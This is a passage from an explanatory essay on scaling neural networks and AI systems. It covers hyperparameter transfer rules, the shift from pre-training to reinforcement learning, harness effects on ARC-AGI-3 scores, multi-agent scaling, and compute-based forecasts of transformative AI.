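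The team also increased the width of a four-layer transformer from 256 to 32,768 without changing its other settings. At almost every point in training, the wider models did at least as well as the narrower ones. Under the standard parametrisation, widening a model with fixed settings can make it worse, so an unsuitable scaling rule can be mistaken for a limit on the benefits of scale.

*Tensor Programs V* reports that even under μP, settings that prevent overfitting, such as weight decay, do not transfer reliably, because their best values depend on the amount of data as well as the size of the model. Lavie and colleagues say that the small model must in practice have a width of at least about 500, and that μP sometimes fails to find the best settings.

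### Other rules also transfer

*Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers* (Everett, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) challenges the claim that μP is the only rule under which settings transfer across widths. The team, at Google DeepMind, trained tens of thousands of transformers under four parametrisations: the standard one, the neural tangent rule, μP and a mean-field rule. The models had 14 widths, from 128 to 16,384, and up to 26.8 billion parameters. Settings transferred across widths under all four rules, provided that each layer had its own suitably scaled learning rate. With Adam, the standard parametrisation gave the best results, using a constant learning rate for the input layer and rates inversely proportional to width for the others.

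The disagreement is about the output layer. Under the standard parametrisation, its initial weights have typical size 1/√n. If training changes each of the n features feeding into it by an amount of order 1, the output changes by a sum of n terms, each of size about 1/√n. If the feature changes are fully aligned with the weights, the sum grows as √n, without limit. If they are unrelated to the weights, the terms largely cancel and the sum stays about the same size at every width. Under μP, the initial output weights have typical size 1/n, so even a fully aligned sum doesn't grow with width.

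Yang and Hu's theory includes full alignment at this point, with good reason. In the two-layer example, the first step of training changes each uᵢ by an amount proportional to vᵢ, so the features move in exactly the direction to which the output is most sensitive. Everett and colleagues assume instead that this alignment stays small throughout training. If so, all four rules allow feature learning in the infinite limit, given the right learning rates.

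They also measured alignment during training on a scale where 0.5 means none and 1 means complete. With Adam, the output layer's alignment peaked above 0.9 under μP and the mean-field rule, but only between 0.7 and 0.8 under the other two rules. Alignment in the hidden layers they plotted never exceeded 0.8. Actual alignment therefore seems to fall between the two assumptions and to depend on the rule used. The measurement does not settle the dispute, because it combines the alignment of the initial weights with that of the changes made during training.

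With suitable learning rates, the standard and neural tangent rules are equivalent, and so are μP and the mean-field rule, apart from rounding errors. The best-performing rule in these experiments has the same learning-rate exponents as μP and differs from it only in the size of the initial output weights. The theory has therefore narrowed the choice a great deal, and ignoring it by using one learning rate for the whole network worsens performance. But neither performance nor transfer singles out μP as canonical, since another rule did better in the same experiments and μP is not the only rule that transfers.

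A parametrisation also depends on the training algorithm. Under μP, as the width n grows, the learning rate for hidden layers stays constant with plain gradient descent but falls as 1/n with Adam. *Training Neural Networks at Any Scale* (Pethick, Antonakopoulos and colleagues, 2025) describes newer algorithms, such as Scion, that have this scaling built in, so the same learning rate suits models of different widths. A developer using them would not have to choose a separate rule for width.

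### Adding depth

Developers also make models deeper, and taking both depth and width to infinity raises a new problem. In a linear network of width n, where each layer multiplies its input by random weights of typical size 1/√n, every layer changes the squared length of the signal by a random factor with mean 1 and variance 2/n. After L layers, the logarithm of the squared length has a variance of about 2L/n. For a network of width 1,000, this is 0.02 with 10 layers and 2 with 1,000 layers.

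The randomness disappears if width goes to infinity while depth stays fixed, but if both grow in proportion, it remains, and its size depends on the ratio of depth to width. In *The Future is Log-Gaussian* (2021), Li, Nica and Roy found such a proportional limit for residual networks, in which each layer, as in a transformer, adds its result to the signal instead of replacing it. In this limit, the logarithm of the signal's size follows a bell curve that depends on the depth-to-width ratio. A developer who doubles both width and depth therefore approaches a different limit from one who only widens the network.

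Shrinking what each layer adds can remove this dependence. If each of the L layers multiplies its contribution by 1/√L before adding it, the variance of the logarithm in the same simple setting is about 4/n at any depth, and it approaches zero as the network widens. Hayou and Yang (2023) found that in residual networks scaled this way, it makes no difference whether width or depth goes to infinity first. Their result is compatible with that of Li, Nica and Roy because the two assume different scalings of the layers. Both results describe networks before training, so neither establishes what a trained network will be like.

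Current recipes for training deep transformers, such as CompleteP (2025), give joint rules for scaling width and depth. Lavie and colleagues tabulate one such recipe, which multiplies each layer's contribution by 1/L, rather than 1/√L, where L is the number of layers. If a developer quadruples the width and doubles the depth, the recipe divides the hidden layers' learning rate and initial variance by four, quadruples their weight decay, and halves each layer's contribution.

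Before training, the layers' contributions are unrelated, so multiplying each by 1/√L keeps their sum at a constant size, while multiplying by 1/L shrinks it toward zero as depth grows. If training aligns the contributions, 1/L keeps the learned part of the sum at a constant size. As with the choice of output weights in wide networks, different assumptions about alignment lead to different scaling rules and different limits.

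These recipes specify how to train a network of a given shape, but not which shape to choose. Lavie and colleagues write that theory does not firmly predict the best depth for a given dataset, or how to divide a fixed number of parameters between depth and width. Liu and Gore's constant ratio is one proposal, but developers have to measure its coefficients for each kind of data and architecture.

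### What a limit tells us about a finite model

For a given rule, theory can establish that a unique limit exists, and in small cases it can predict performance. Yang and Hu calculated the infinite-width limit for Word2Vec and for a test of learning handwritten characters from a few examples. The limit outperformed the finite networks they trained, and those networks approached it as they became wider.

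Large language models are much further from the conditions of the theory. The derivations assume that the network's width far exceeds the number of training steps. Everett and colleagues trained each model in their main experiments for 50,000 steps, so even the widest, with a width of 16,384, did not meet this condition. The theory also takes width to infinity while holding the amount of training fixed, whereas compute-optimal training increases the data along with the model. In additional experiments on compute-optimal training, Everett and colleagues found that learning rates probably need to fall more steeply with width than in their main runs.

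Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021) argue in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* that if a smooth infinite-width limit exists, then for a fixed dataset the gap between a wide network's loss and the limiting loss is inversely proportional to width. Doubling the width would halve the gap. The argument doesn't determine the limiting loss, which can differ between two scaling rules with the same rate of approach, or which abilities come with that loss. When data and model size grow together, the loss can also follow other power laws, with exponents that depend on the data.

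Settings copied from a small model can work well in a large one even though the small model is not close to the infinite limit in every respect. *Tensor Programs V* points out that if it were, there would be no reason to train the large model. The best learning rate must therefore settle down at a fairly small width, while the network's function and loss keep changing as it gets wider. Yang, Hu and colleagues found this useful in practice but could not explain it. A developer can learn from a 40-million-parameter model how to train one with 6.7 billion parameters, but still has to train the larger model to find out what it can do.

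## What developers scaled from 2019 to 2026

Developers keep training larger models to find out what they can do, and their releases form an observational record of scaling. Successive systems usually differ in several inputs at once, and developers publish little about most of them. Outsiders can see which inputs grew and roughly when, but not what the same money would have achieved if it had been spent differently.

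| Systems | What mainly grew | Other inputs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-3 (2020) | Parameters, more than 100-fold | Training compute also rose about 100-fold |
| Gopher (2021) to Chinchilla (2022) | Training text, nearly fivefold | Parameters fell to a quarter, at about equal compute |
| GPT-4 (2023) to GPT-4.5 (2025) | Pre-training compute, about tenfold | Training spread over several clusters of chips |
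| o1 (2024) and o3 (2025) | Reinforcement learning and length of reasoning | Pre-training compute uncertain |
| GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 (2025) | Reinforcement learning and other post-training | Compute for the final training run probably fell |
| Systems of 2026 | Memory and tools in the harness, number of agents | Models changed at the same time |

### Larger models, then more text

GPT-3 was the boldest use of the scaling approach that Kaplan's team recommended. *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* reports that researchers at first mostly scorned it as a colossal waste of compute for moderate gains on benchmarks. Half a year later, samples of the model's writing had impressed many of the same people. The benchmarks of the time had apparently missed much of what the extra parameters provided, so even this simple form of scaling looked like a failure or a success depending on the measure.

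After Chinchilla, developers turned to training smaller models on more text, partly because small models are cheaper to run. Gwern's notes from 2025 describe a "massive shift to focusing on small models". According to the same notes, mixture-of-experts models by then combined many small experts with a core that processes every token, and barely resembled the designs of 2021. Parameter counts are therefore a poor way to compare scale across those years.

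### GPT-4.5 and the return to pre-training

Until GPT-4, OpenAI increased training compute about 100-fold with each whole-numbered generation, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). The increase for GPT-4.5 was smaller, and *Notes and updates on GPT-5* puts its pre-training compute at roughly ten times that of GPT-4. Even so, no single cluster had enough compute for the run, according to OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, whom Lockwood quotes in *GPT 4.5*. OpenAI charged $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens for GPT-4.5, which was 15 and 10 times the price of its earlier GPT-4o.

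GPT-4.5 disappointed people in coding, where competition was fiercest. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, believes OpenAI considered it worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic.

This does not show that pre-training had stopped working. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, the blogger tmychow relates the benchmark results of Meta's Llama 3 models to their pre-training compute. Meta released eight text-only models within eight months of 2024, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, so differences between them probably owe little to improved methods. The post uses the slope of that relationship to predict what ten times GPT-4's compute should achieve, and GPT-4.5 did at least as well as predicted.

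The comparison applies a slope from one company's models to another company's data and architecture, and experiments on both give reason to distrust such transfers. Still, it helps separate how well GPT-4.5 performed from whether it was worth the money. The model may have been exactly as good as the pre-training path implied but still a poor purchase, because another path had begun to offer more for the money.

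### GPT-5 and the untested combination

GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely used less compute in its final training run than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI. Another hundredfold increase in compute would have taken about 10²⁷ FLOP of pre-training by Transformer's estimate, or a million times the compute used to train GPT-2.

Epoch AI attributes this to a change in the returns to different inputs. Most developers used to use about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training, which includes reinforcement learning and any other training after pre-training. Around September 2024, new methods made tripling the small amount of post-training compute at least as useful as tripling the large amount of pre-training compute. As a rough estimate, these methods let a developer match a model's performance with a tenth of the pre-training compute. In Epoch AI's illustration, $20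 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training match what previously took $200 million and $2 million, so the final run costs about a ninth as much.

OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI suggests that it didn't have time. Experiments on large models are slow, good training tasks take months to design, and Anthropic's models had been ahead in coding. Nobody outside OpenAI can say how good a model with GPT-4.5's pre-training and a much larger share of reinforcement learning would have been in August 2025. OpenAI's choice reflects deadlines and a shortage of chips for experiments as well as the returns to each input, so it's weak evidence about which path was canonical by optimality.

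Whether compute fell from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 depends on what one counts. Epoch AI's estimate covers only the final training run. OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development seems to have grown from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total than developing GPT-4.5. These figures are uncertain and based on press reports, but the two measures differ greatly. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went into experiments, not into training the models it released or running them for users.

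It's also unclear whether a small model's total compute should include the compute used to train a larger model that generated its training text. The name "GPT-5" covers a family of models and a router that selects which one answers each question, so it doesn't identify a single model.

In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. The largest training runs, though, grew about fivefold a year, which compounds to more than 50-fold over two and a half years. The models with the most compute were often not the best, so a forecaster who had tracked the largest runs would have been misled.

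Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger training runs with GPT-6, once post-training had become too large a part of the total to keep increasing cheaply. When GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credited years of work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment together. It gives no amounts for any of the three, so it does not settle whether Epoch AI was right.

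### How reinforcement learning and longer reasoning raise scores

In reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, a model learns by trial and error. It makes many attempts at, for example, a mathematics problem whose answer the developer already has. A program marks the attempts, and training makes the steps in the successful ones more likely. If the model solves the problem once in twenty attempts, repeated training can make the reasoning that worked its usual approach. If it never succeeds, every attempt gets the same mark, so there is no successful attempt for training to reinforce.

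A model can reason for longer without any change to its parameters. A standard transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits what it can compute before it writes the first word of an answer. Writing down intermediate results lets it use each one in the next step. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* adds that this also lets a model detect its own mistakes and change its approach.

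A developer can also use test-time compute to make separate attempts at the same problem. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of being right, twenty attempts will include at least one correct answer 64% of the time, and a hundred will do so 99% of the time. The score rises accordingly if a program can recognise the correct answer, but otherwise the developer has no reliable way to choose among the attempts.

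The two inputs reinforce each other, because reinforcement learning teaches a model to use a long chain of reasoning well. Ord thinks most of the benefit comes from this. But Ord also notes that some reasoning models beat their base models in mathematics and science even with the reasoning switched off, which supports people who emphasize the training itself. Some of the gain is therefore in the parameters.

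Both inputs help most with problems that have checkable answers a model can reach step by step. MIRI estimated that reasoning improves performance as much as ten times more training compute would, using results from GPQA, MATH and a mock version of AIME, which test science and competition mathematics with definite answers. Programs can't mark essays as reliably as these tests, and a model that never learned the date of an obscure battle is unlikely to deduce it by thinking for longer. Chen and colleagues' looped model showed a similar divide between reasoning and factual knowledge.

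A developer who moves money from pre-training to reinforcement learning therefore changes the model's mix of abilities as well as their overall level. Epoch AI likewise cautions that its tenfold figure varies with the benchmark.

Astra's gains over the model it replaced were uneven too. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* summarises independent tests by the firm Artificial Analysis. In these tests, Astra's hallucination rate on a knowledge test was 51%, down from its predecessor's 92%. It also did better on long office tasks, but worse on banking support, scientific programming and reasoning over long documents. No one has shown which change in the inputs caused which result.

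### Ord's estimates and the reply

Few developers publish figures for reinforcement learning, so Ord estimated its returns from OpenAI's charts. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) sets out his calculation and disputes some of its implications. The two charts, which OpenAI published when it announced o1, plot accuracy on AIME against the logarithm of compute, each over a roughly 100-fold range. Accuracy rose from around 20% to 80% with more test-time compute, and from around 33% to 66% with more reinforcement-learning compute.

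Ord treats the slope for reinforcement learning as half the slope for test-time compute. Going from 20% to 80% would then take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute, compared with 100 times more test-time compute. The multiplier for reinforcement learning is the square of the one for test-time compute, so ten times more reinforcement learning compute would help about as much as three times more test-time compute.

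The figure of 10,000 is sensitive to small errors in reading the charts. A gain of 33 points is slightly more than half of 60, and using 33 instead of rounding to half gives about 4,300. OpenAI had also removed the numbers from the compute axes. Ord's rate was broadly consistent with a later training curve for o3 and with comparisons between o1, o3 and GPT-5, but Epoch AI considers the evidence thin.

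If the rate holds, developers cannot repeat the early gains with so little additional compute. When reinforcement learning uses 1% as much compute as pre-training, increasing it tenfold adds only 9% to total training compute. Once the two are equal, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord expects developers to rely instead on test-time compute, which is needed again for every use and which, in his view, gives a model more time without making it more intelligent.

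Epoch AI accepts that reinforcement learning helps largely by making longer outputs useful, but argues that those outputs don't stay expensive. Once a model has found a good solution through long reasoning, the developer can train another model on that reasoning. The new model may then reach the solution with fewer parameters, and developers can also train models to reason more concisely. The test-time compute of one generation thus becomes part of the next generation's training. Ord himself considers it crucial for governance whether companies use inference mainly to serve customers or as part of an internal training programme.

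The cost of scoring roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a collection of difficult mathematics problems, fell about threefold between April and December 2025. OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens in April, and GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December, but OpenAI charged more per token for the newer model. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the cost of a fixed level of performance generally falls by a factor of five to ten each year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $500 two years later.

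Some of this fall comes from better chips and more efficient software, so it doesn't measure how much reasoning developers have trained back into their models. Epoch AI also warns that small models trained on the output of larger ones tend to be brittle, and that benchmarks may overstate their abilities. Models below a certain size may never become good general agents, however much of this training they get.

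The slope can change with the training method. Epoch AI points to a study in which a newer recipe for reinforcement learning had more than twice the slope of GRPO, a widely used algorithm. If the slope in Ord's charts doubled, going from 20% to 80% would take 100 times more compute instead of 10,000 times. But the study used far less compute than o1 or o3, so its slopes can't be assumed to hold for frontier models.

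Much of the disagreement comes from comparing two different quantities, and Ord and Epoch AI could both be right. Ord estimates what happens when a developer increases one input and keeps the method the same, while Epoch AI estimates how the price of a given ability falls as everything improves. Ord's rates would therefore be wrong for predicting what o1's abilities cost two years later, and Epoch AI's trend does not show how much more a developer must spend to get beyond the current frontier.

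Rising spending on test-time compute is also ambiguous, because it can come from using more compute on the same task or from taking on larger tasks. The forum post *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* draws this distinction, and Ord's reply in February 2026 largely supports it. He estimates by eye that at low budgets the length of task a model can complete grows faster than the compute it uses, for some models as the fifth power of compute or more, before returns become poor at higher budgets. A single rate of return on test-time compute would average over these two ranges.

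### One model on two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games in which the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. Humans can solve all of them. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which built the benchmark, published two best scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%. The difference came mainly from the harness.

As ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains, the Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface, and the model has to choose which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI designed for its own models to preserve Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations, so that the model can keep using earlier work. The table gives the score and total cost at each level of reasoning effort.

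| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

Going from low to maximum effort raised the score by 45 points with the Standard harness, but by less than one point with the other harness. A researcher measuring the returns to test-time compute would therefore get a steep curve or a flat one from the same model on the same games, depending on the harness. The flat curve is partly due to a score of 98% leaving little room for improvement. But Astra with no reasoning effort on the other harness still beat Astra with maximum effort on the Standard harness by 34 points, at a slightly lower cost.

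OpenAI had found a similar effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages when the history grew too long. The model had to work out each game again from only a record of its moves and brief notes. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized older messages instead of dropping them, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used a sixth as many output tokens.

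Comparing scores from different harnesses can exaggerate progress between models. Many reports, including TNW's, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still an enormous improvement. Harnesses can also hide differences between models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% under the official conditions, while Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims a nearly perfect score for it with the toolkit's own harness. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, though TNW reports that Opus 5 also cleared every level with a harness from Nvidia.

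OpenAI argues that evaluators should use the settings it uses to train and deploy its models. ARC Prize wants a common interface so that it can compare models from different companies, and it now publishes results from both setups. OpenAI has a point, because a common harness disadvantages models that learned to rely on memory the harness removes. Luke Metz's image classifiers had a similar problem because he used the same learning rate at every width. But provider-specific harnesses make it unclear how much of an improvement comes from the model.

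Which harness to use depends on what someone wants to forecast. The provider's harness is more relevant to what customers will be able to do, while the common harness is more relevant to how the underlying models are improving. The two curves aren't interchangeable, and a curve that switches harness partway through doesn't describe any single system.

A more recent benchmark, GDPx, tests models as the provider argued they should be tested, running each in its maker's own harness where possible. The research firm SemiAnalysis published it in November 2026, with realistic tasks from 11 professional fields. According to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 12%, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 10.9% and Astra at 9.6%. SemiAnalysis thinks that safety filters held back Opus and Astra, and Astra moves into first place when the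 three fields in which the filters intervened are excluded. Such a test therefore measures the filters as well as the model. Every model scored zero in law, which suggests that the success on games has not extended equally to all fields.

### Many agents working at once

In 2026, developers also began to run many agents together, each a copy of a model that can use tools. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), for example, announced a proof that the equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time. A group of around 10,000 agents reached the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. They sent 2.7 million messages and used about 130 billion output tokens. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

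More than the number of agents had changed. The agents ran on an unreleased model that OpenAI describes as significantly more capable than Astra, and OpenAI replaced it with a further trained version during the effort. OpenAI also gave them the solution to a related problem about fluids without viscosity, which nearly 100 agents had already solved in about 50 hours. Staff had the most useful ideas from each group collected and passed on to the others. OpenAI does not report how well smaller groups of the same model did on the same problem, so it is unclear how much the additional agents contributed compared with the better model or better guidance.

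Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, did run such a comparison, on a much smaller scale. They had a single model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, play the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3. Some agents worked alone, while others shared a directory where they could post findings, failures and partial solutions. Nobody assigned them roles. A game counted as solved if any agent in the group completed it.

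Three independent agents solved 1.4% of the games on average, and three communicating agents solved 4.6%. Five independent agents solved 2.2%, and five communicating agents solved 8.0%. Park and colleagues calculated that it would take 13 independent agents to match the communicating team of three and 33 to match the team of five. A single agent failed at one game in all 64 attempts, but teams of five solved it in 65% of theirs. Most of the improvement came from a few such games, and the majority of games remained unsolved with or without communication.

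The teams also used nearly twice as many tokens as the same number of independent agents, so their advantage came partly from more compute. But independent agents needed 4.9 times as many tokens as a team of five to reach the same solve rate. Two systems with the same model and the same test-time compute can therefore differ in what they can do because the agents in one of them communicate. Path independence fails here if total test-time compute is the summary number.

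Communication between agents did not always help. Independent agents did better when each had less than about 400,000 output tokens, apparently because communicating agents spend effort coordinating at the start. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of work at a computer's command line, two communicating agents did no better than two separate attempts. Park and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a reliable way to tell which partial solution is better. As with reinforcement learning, the gains are largest where a system can check its progress.

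How far such gains extend is uncertain. Ramez Naam argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that the returns to adding agents diminish extremely quickly on hard problems. In his illustration, doubling output takes four times as many agents if output grows as the square root of their number, but 1,024 times as many if the exponent is 0.1. He interprets the clearest evidence from larger teams as showing logarithmic returns or worse, meaning that each tenfold increase in agents adds no more than the last.

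Park's results look better than that, since the advantage over independent agents grew between three and five agents, but the team expects returns may diminish beyond five. Naam extrapolates his curves to a billion agents but acknowledges that the data are scarce. Neither set of experiments used anywhere near the 10,000 agents in OpenAI's effort.

Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) find in *Language model teams as distributed systems* that the gains from teams of models follow known laws of parallel computing, and that the structure of the task determines how large the gains are. Under Amdahl's law, the classic example, if a tenth of a job has to be done in sequence, ten agents can finish it at most about five times as fast as one, and no number of agents can finish it more than ten times as fast. A forecaster who treats the number of agents as the next input to scale would need a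 separate curve for each kind of task.

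## Forecasts that run from compute to capability

It is easier to estimate how much compute developers will be able to buy than what the resulting systems will do, so several influential forecasts started from compute and added a rule for converting it into capability. Each rule includes an assumption about how inputs other than compute grow, and between 2020 and 2023 forecasters usually took that assumption from the scaling laws current at the time.

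### Biological anchors

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) asked how much compute it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Nobody had built such a system, so she used the human brain as a guide.

She estimates that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and assumes that a transformative model would need ten times as much, or F = 10¹⁶. Typical networks perform 1 to 100 operations per parameter each time they process an input, and she expects the model to process 0.1 to 10 inputs per second. From these ranges she chooses about 30 operations per parameter per second. Dividing F by this figure gives the model P = 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses.

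Cotra assumes that the number of data points needed to train a model grows as K × P^α, where P is the number of parameters. In one worked example she uses K = 1,700 and α = 0.8, so a model with ten times the parameters needs about 6.3 times the data. Her forecast follows this scaling path, which is close to the pattern Kaplan's team had seen.

The last input is the effective horizon length, H. Epoch AI's *grokking bioanchors* describes it as the amount of data required to tell whether a small change to the system makes it better or worse. For writing grammatical English, one word may be enough. For learning new skills as efficiently as a human does, it may take months or years of experience, because natural selection shaped that ability over whole generations. The full estimate is

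training compute = F × H × K × P^α.

Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty. With median horizons of 32 seconds, 8.8 hours and about a year, her median estimates were roughly 10³¹, 3 × 10³⁴ and 10³⁸ FLOP. A transformative model would probably need a mixture of skills, and the average horizon depends heavily on the mixture. In one of her examples, the tasks have horizons from one second to 32 years. A fraction q of the training data goes to the shortest tasks, the same fraction of the remainder to the next shortest, and so on. The average horizon is 4.4 years if q is 0.2 and 15 minutes if q is 0.8.

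She also considered a model that runs at the same speed but has only about 750 million parameters, one for each byte of the human genome. The median then falls to about 3 × 10³³ FLOP, even with horizons of years. Such a network would perform millions of operations per parameter, while ordinary networks perform at most about a hundred, and she doubted that researchers could design one soon. Her main estimates therefore apply only if developers keep enlarging networks of the 2020 type.

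### The same forecast on different paths

Hoffmann's team found that data should grow in proportion to parameters, and readers of Cotra's report disagreed about what this meant for her forecast. In the discussion under nostalgebraist's *[Link] Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Jacob Hilton pointed out that a model 100,000 times larger than current ones would need ten times more compute than she had estimated, since 100,000^0.2 = 10. He thought this would delay the forecast by a few years. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that the finding should bring the date closer, because developers had just learned how to reach any given level of performance with less compute.

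Recalculating the short-horizon estimate shows both effects. The first row of the table uses F = 10¹⁶, H = 32 seconds, P = 3 × 10¹⁴, K = 1,700 and α = 0.8. The second row has the same model size but 20 data points per parameter. The third row has the model size and amount of data that reach the first row's loss with the least compute, according to Hoffmann's formula with the published constants (A = 406.4, a = 0.34, B = 410.7, b = 0.28) and each data point counted as a token. The number of operations per parameter is the same in every row.

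| What stays fixed | Parameters | Data points | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain-based size, data growing as P^0.8 | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 6.5 × 10¹⁴ | 2.1 × 10³² |
| Brain-based size, 20 data points per parameter | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 6.0 × 10¹⁵ | 1.9 × 10³³ |
| Loss of the first row, best split | 1.0 × 10¹³ | 3.2 × 10¹⁵ | 3.4 × 10³¹ |

The new data rule raises the estimate about ninefold if the size is fixed, while the best split lowers it sixfold if the loss is fixed. These ratios matter more here than the totals, which are all higher than Cotra's median of 10³¹. That median came from combining whole probability distributions. The third row also extrapolates a formula for text far beyond the range of any experiment.

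nostalgebraist identified the reason for the disagreement. The brain comparison fixes how much compute the model needs to run, and therefore its size, so the forecast always waits for a sufficiently expensive model. If developers learn to get the same performance from a smaller one, the forecast doesn't register the improvement. He added that Cotra's range for α was broad and gave substantial weight to linear growth, so Hoffmann's result was less of a surprise to her full model than to the single value of 0.8.

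### How the forecast fared

The data rule turned out to be a minor problem. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the original forecast centred on the 2050s, and Cotra moved her own estimate to 2040 in 2022. Tom Davidson's 2023 version, which allowed for AI speeding up AI research, had a median of 2043. Both forecasts expected compute, adjusted for better methods, to grow 3.6-fold a year. A 2025 review by John Crox, using Epoch AI's data, put the actual rate at 10.7-fold. Most of the difference came from better methods, which tripled efficiency each year instead of raising it by the expected 30%. With the corrected rates, Davidson's model gives 2030.

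Over ten years, the difference between 3.6-fold and 10.7-fold annual growth compounds to a factor of about 54,000. The ninefold difference between the two data rules equals less than two years of growth, even at the slower rate. If the rest of Astral Codex Ten's account is right, a forecaster who had chosen the right split between parameters and data in 2020 would still have predicted a date that was far too late. We can't yet check the revised date of 2030.

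Cotra's low rate came mainly from a study of image classifiers, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 model, fell 44-fold in seven years. She allowed for slower progress on a transformative task, and said she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other. Astral Codex Ten argues that matching AlexNet was too easy a test, because later research found that the measured rate varies about tenfold between easy and hard tasks. If so, progress in methods may not have a single rate.

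Later uses of the brain comparison have moved the uncertainty to the search for algorithms. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues that developers already have enough compute to match a human brain's operation (10¹⁵ FLOP per second) and its learning up to about age 30 (10²⁴ FLOP), and enough data for most tasks, but lack an algorithm as good as the brain's. He assumes that the total compute needed to find one lies between what the field has already used, at most about 10³⁰ FLOP, and an evolutionary limit of 10⁴⁵ FLOP, with every power of ten in that range equally likely. If total compute use grows 1,000-fold by 2030, the search will cover three of the fifteen powers of ten, which gives a 20% chance of finding the algorithm by then. He halves this to 10% for uncertainty about the model. The estimate doesn't need a rule for how data grows with parameters, but it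 still assumes that progress in the search for algorithms increases with compute.

### Forecasts that go through loss

Lukas Finnveden's essay *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, also from 2020, plotted the test scores of GPT-3 and its smaller versions against their loss and extended the curves to losses that no model had yet reached. Such a forecast goes from compute to loss, then from loss to scores. The choice of path matters more for the first step, for which the essay used Kaplan's scaling law because that was the law available. For models trained on the same text, changes in size or architecture have fairly little effect on the second step, though scores on individual tests can still be hard to predict.

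*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) derives a formula for how much extra compute Kaplan's rule requires if Hoffmann's formula is correct. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, Kaplan's split between parameters and tokens is about as good as the best one. At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, it needs 3.7 times as much compute as the best split to reach the same loss. At 10²⁵ FLOP, Kaplan's rule gives a model with 6.4 trillion parameters trained on only 260 billion tokens, which takes about 46 times as much compute as necessary. A forecaster who knows which scores correspond to which loss could therefore still badly misjudge the compute needed to reach them.

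Epoch AI's Direct Approach, published in 2023, measures a model by how well it imitates human writing instead of by test scores. As Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* explains, a judge reads text from either a human scientist or a language model and tries to work out which wrote it. If the judge would need more text than a scientific paper contains to tell them apart, the model can write papers that pass as human work. Epoch AI assumes that such a model is as good at science as a scientist, and that automating science would be transformative.

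A model's loss determines how quickly an ideal judge can tell its text from human text. Let r be the removable part of the loss, L − E. If E is the true unpredictability of human text, each token of human writing gives the judge r units of evidence on average. Going from even odds to 90% certainty takes ln 9, or about 2.2, units of evidence, so the judge needs roughly 2.2/r tokens. Human judges are slower, so Epoch AI multiplies the number of tokens by a slowdown factor φ.

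Suppose, for illustration, that a paper is 10,000 tokens long and φ is 10. (Epoch AI used ranges for both.) An ideal judge must then need 1,000 tokens, so r has to fall to 0.0022. With Hoffmann's constants, compute-optimal training reaches that value at about 10³⁷ FLOP. Compute along that frontier grows as 1/r^6.5, so doubling φ to 20 cuts the required compute about 90-fold. Convergence Analysis also found the forecast fairly sensitive to changes in φ and in the required length of text.

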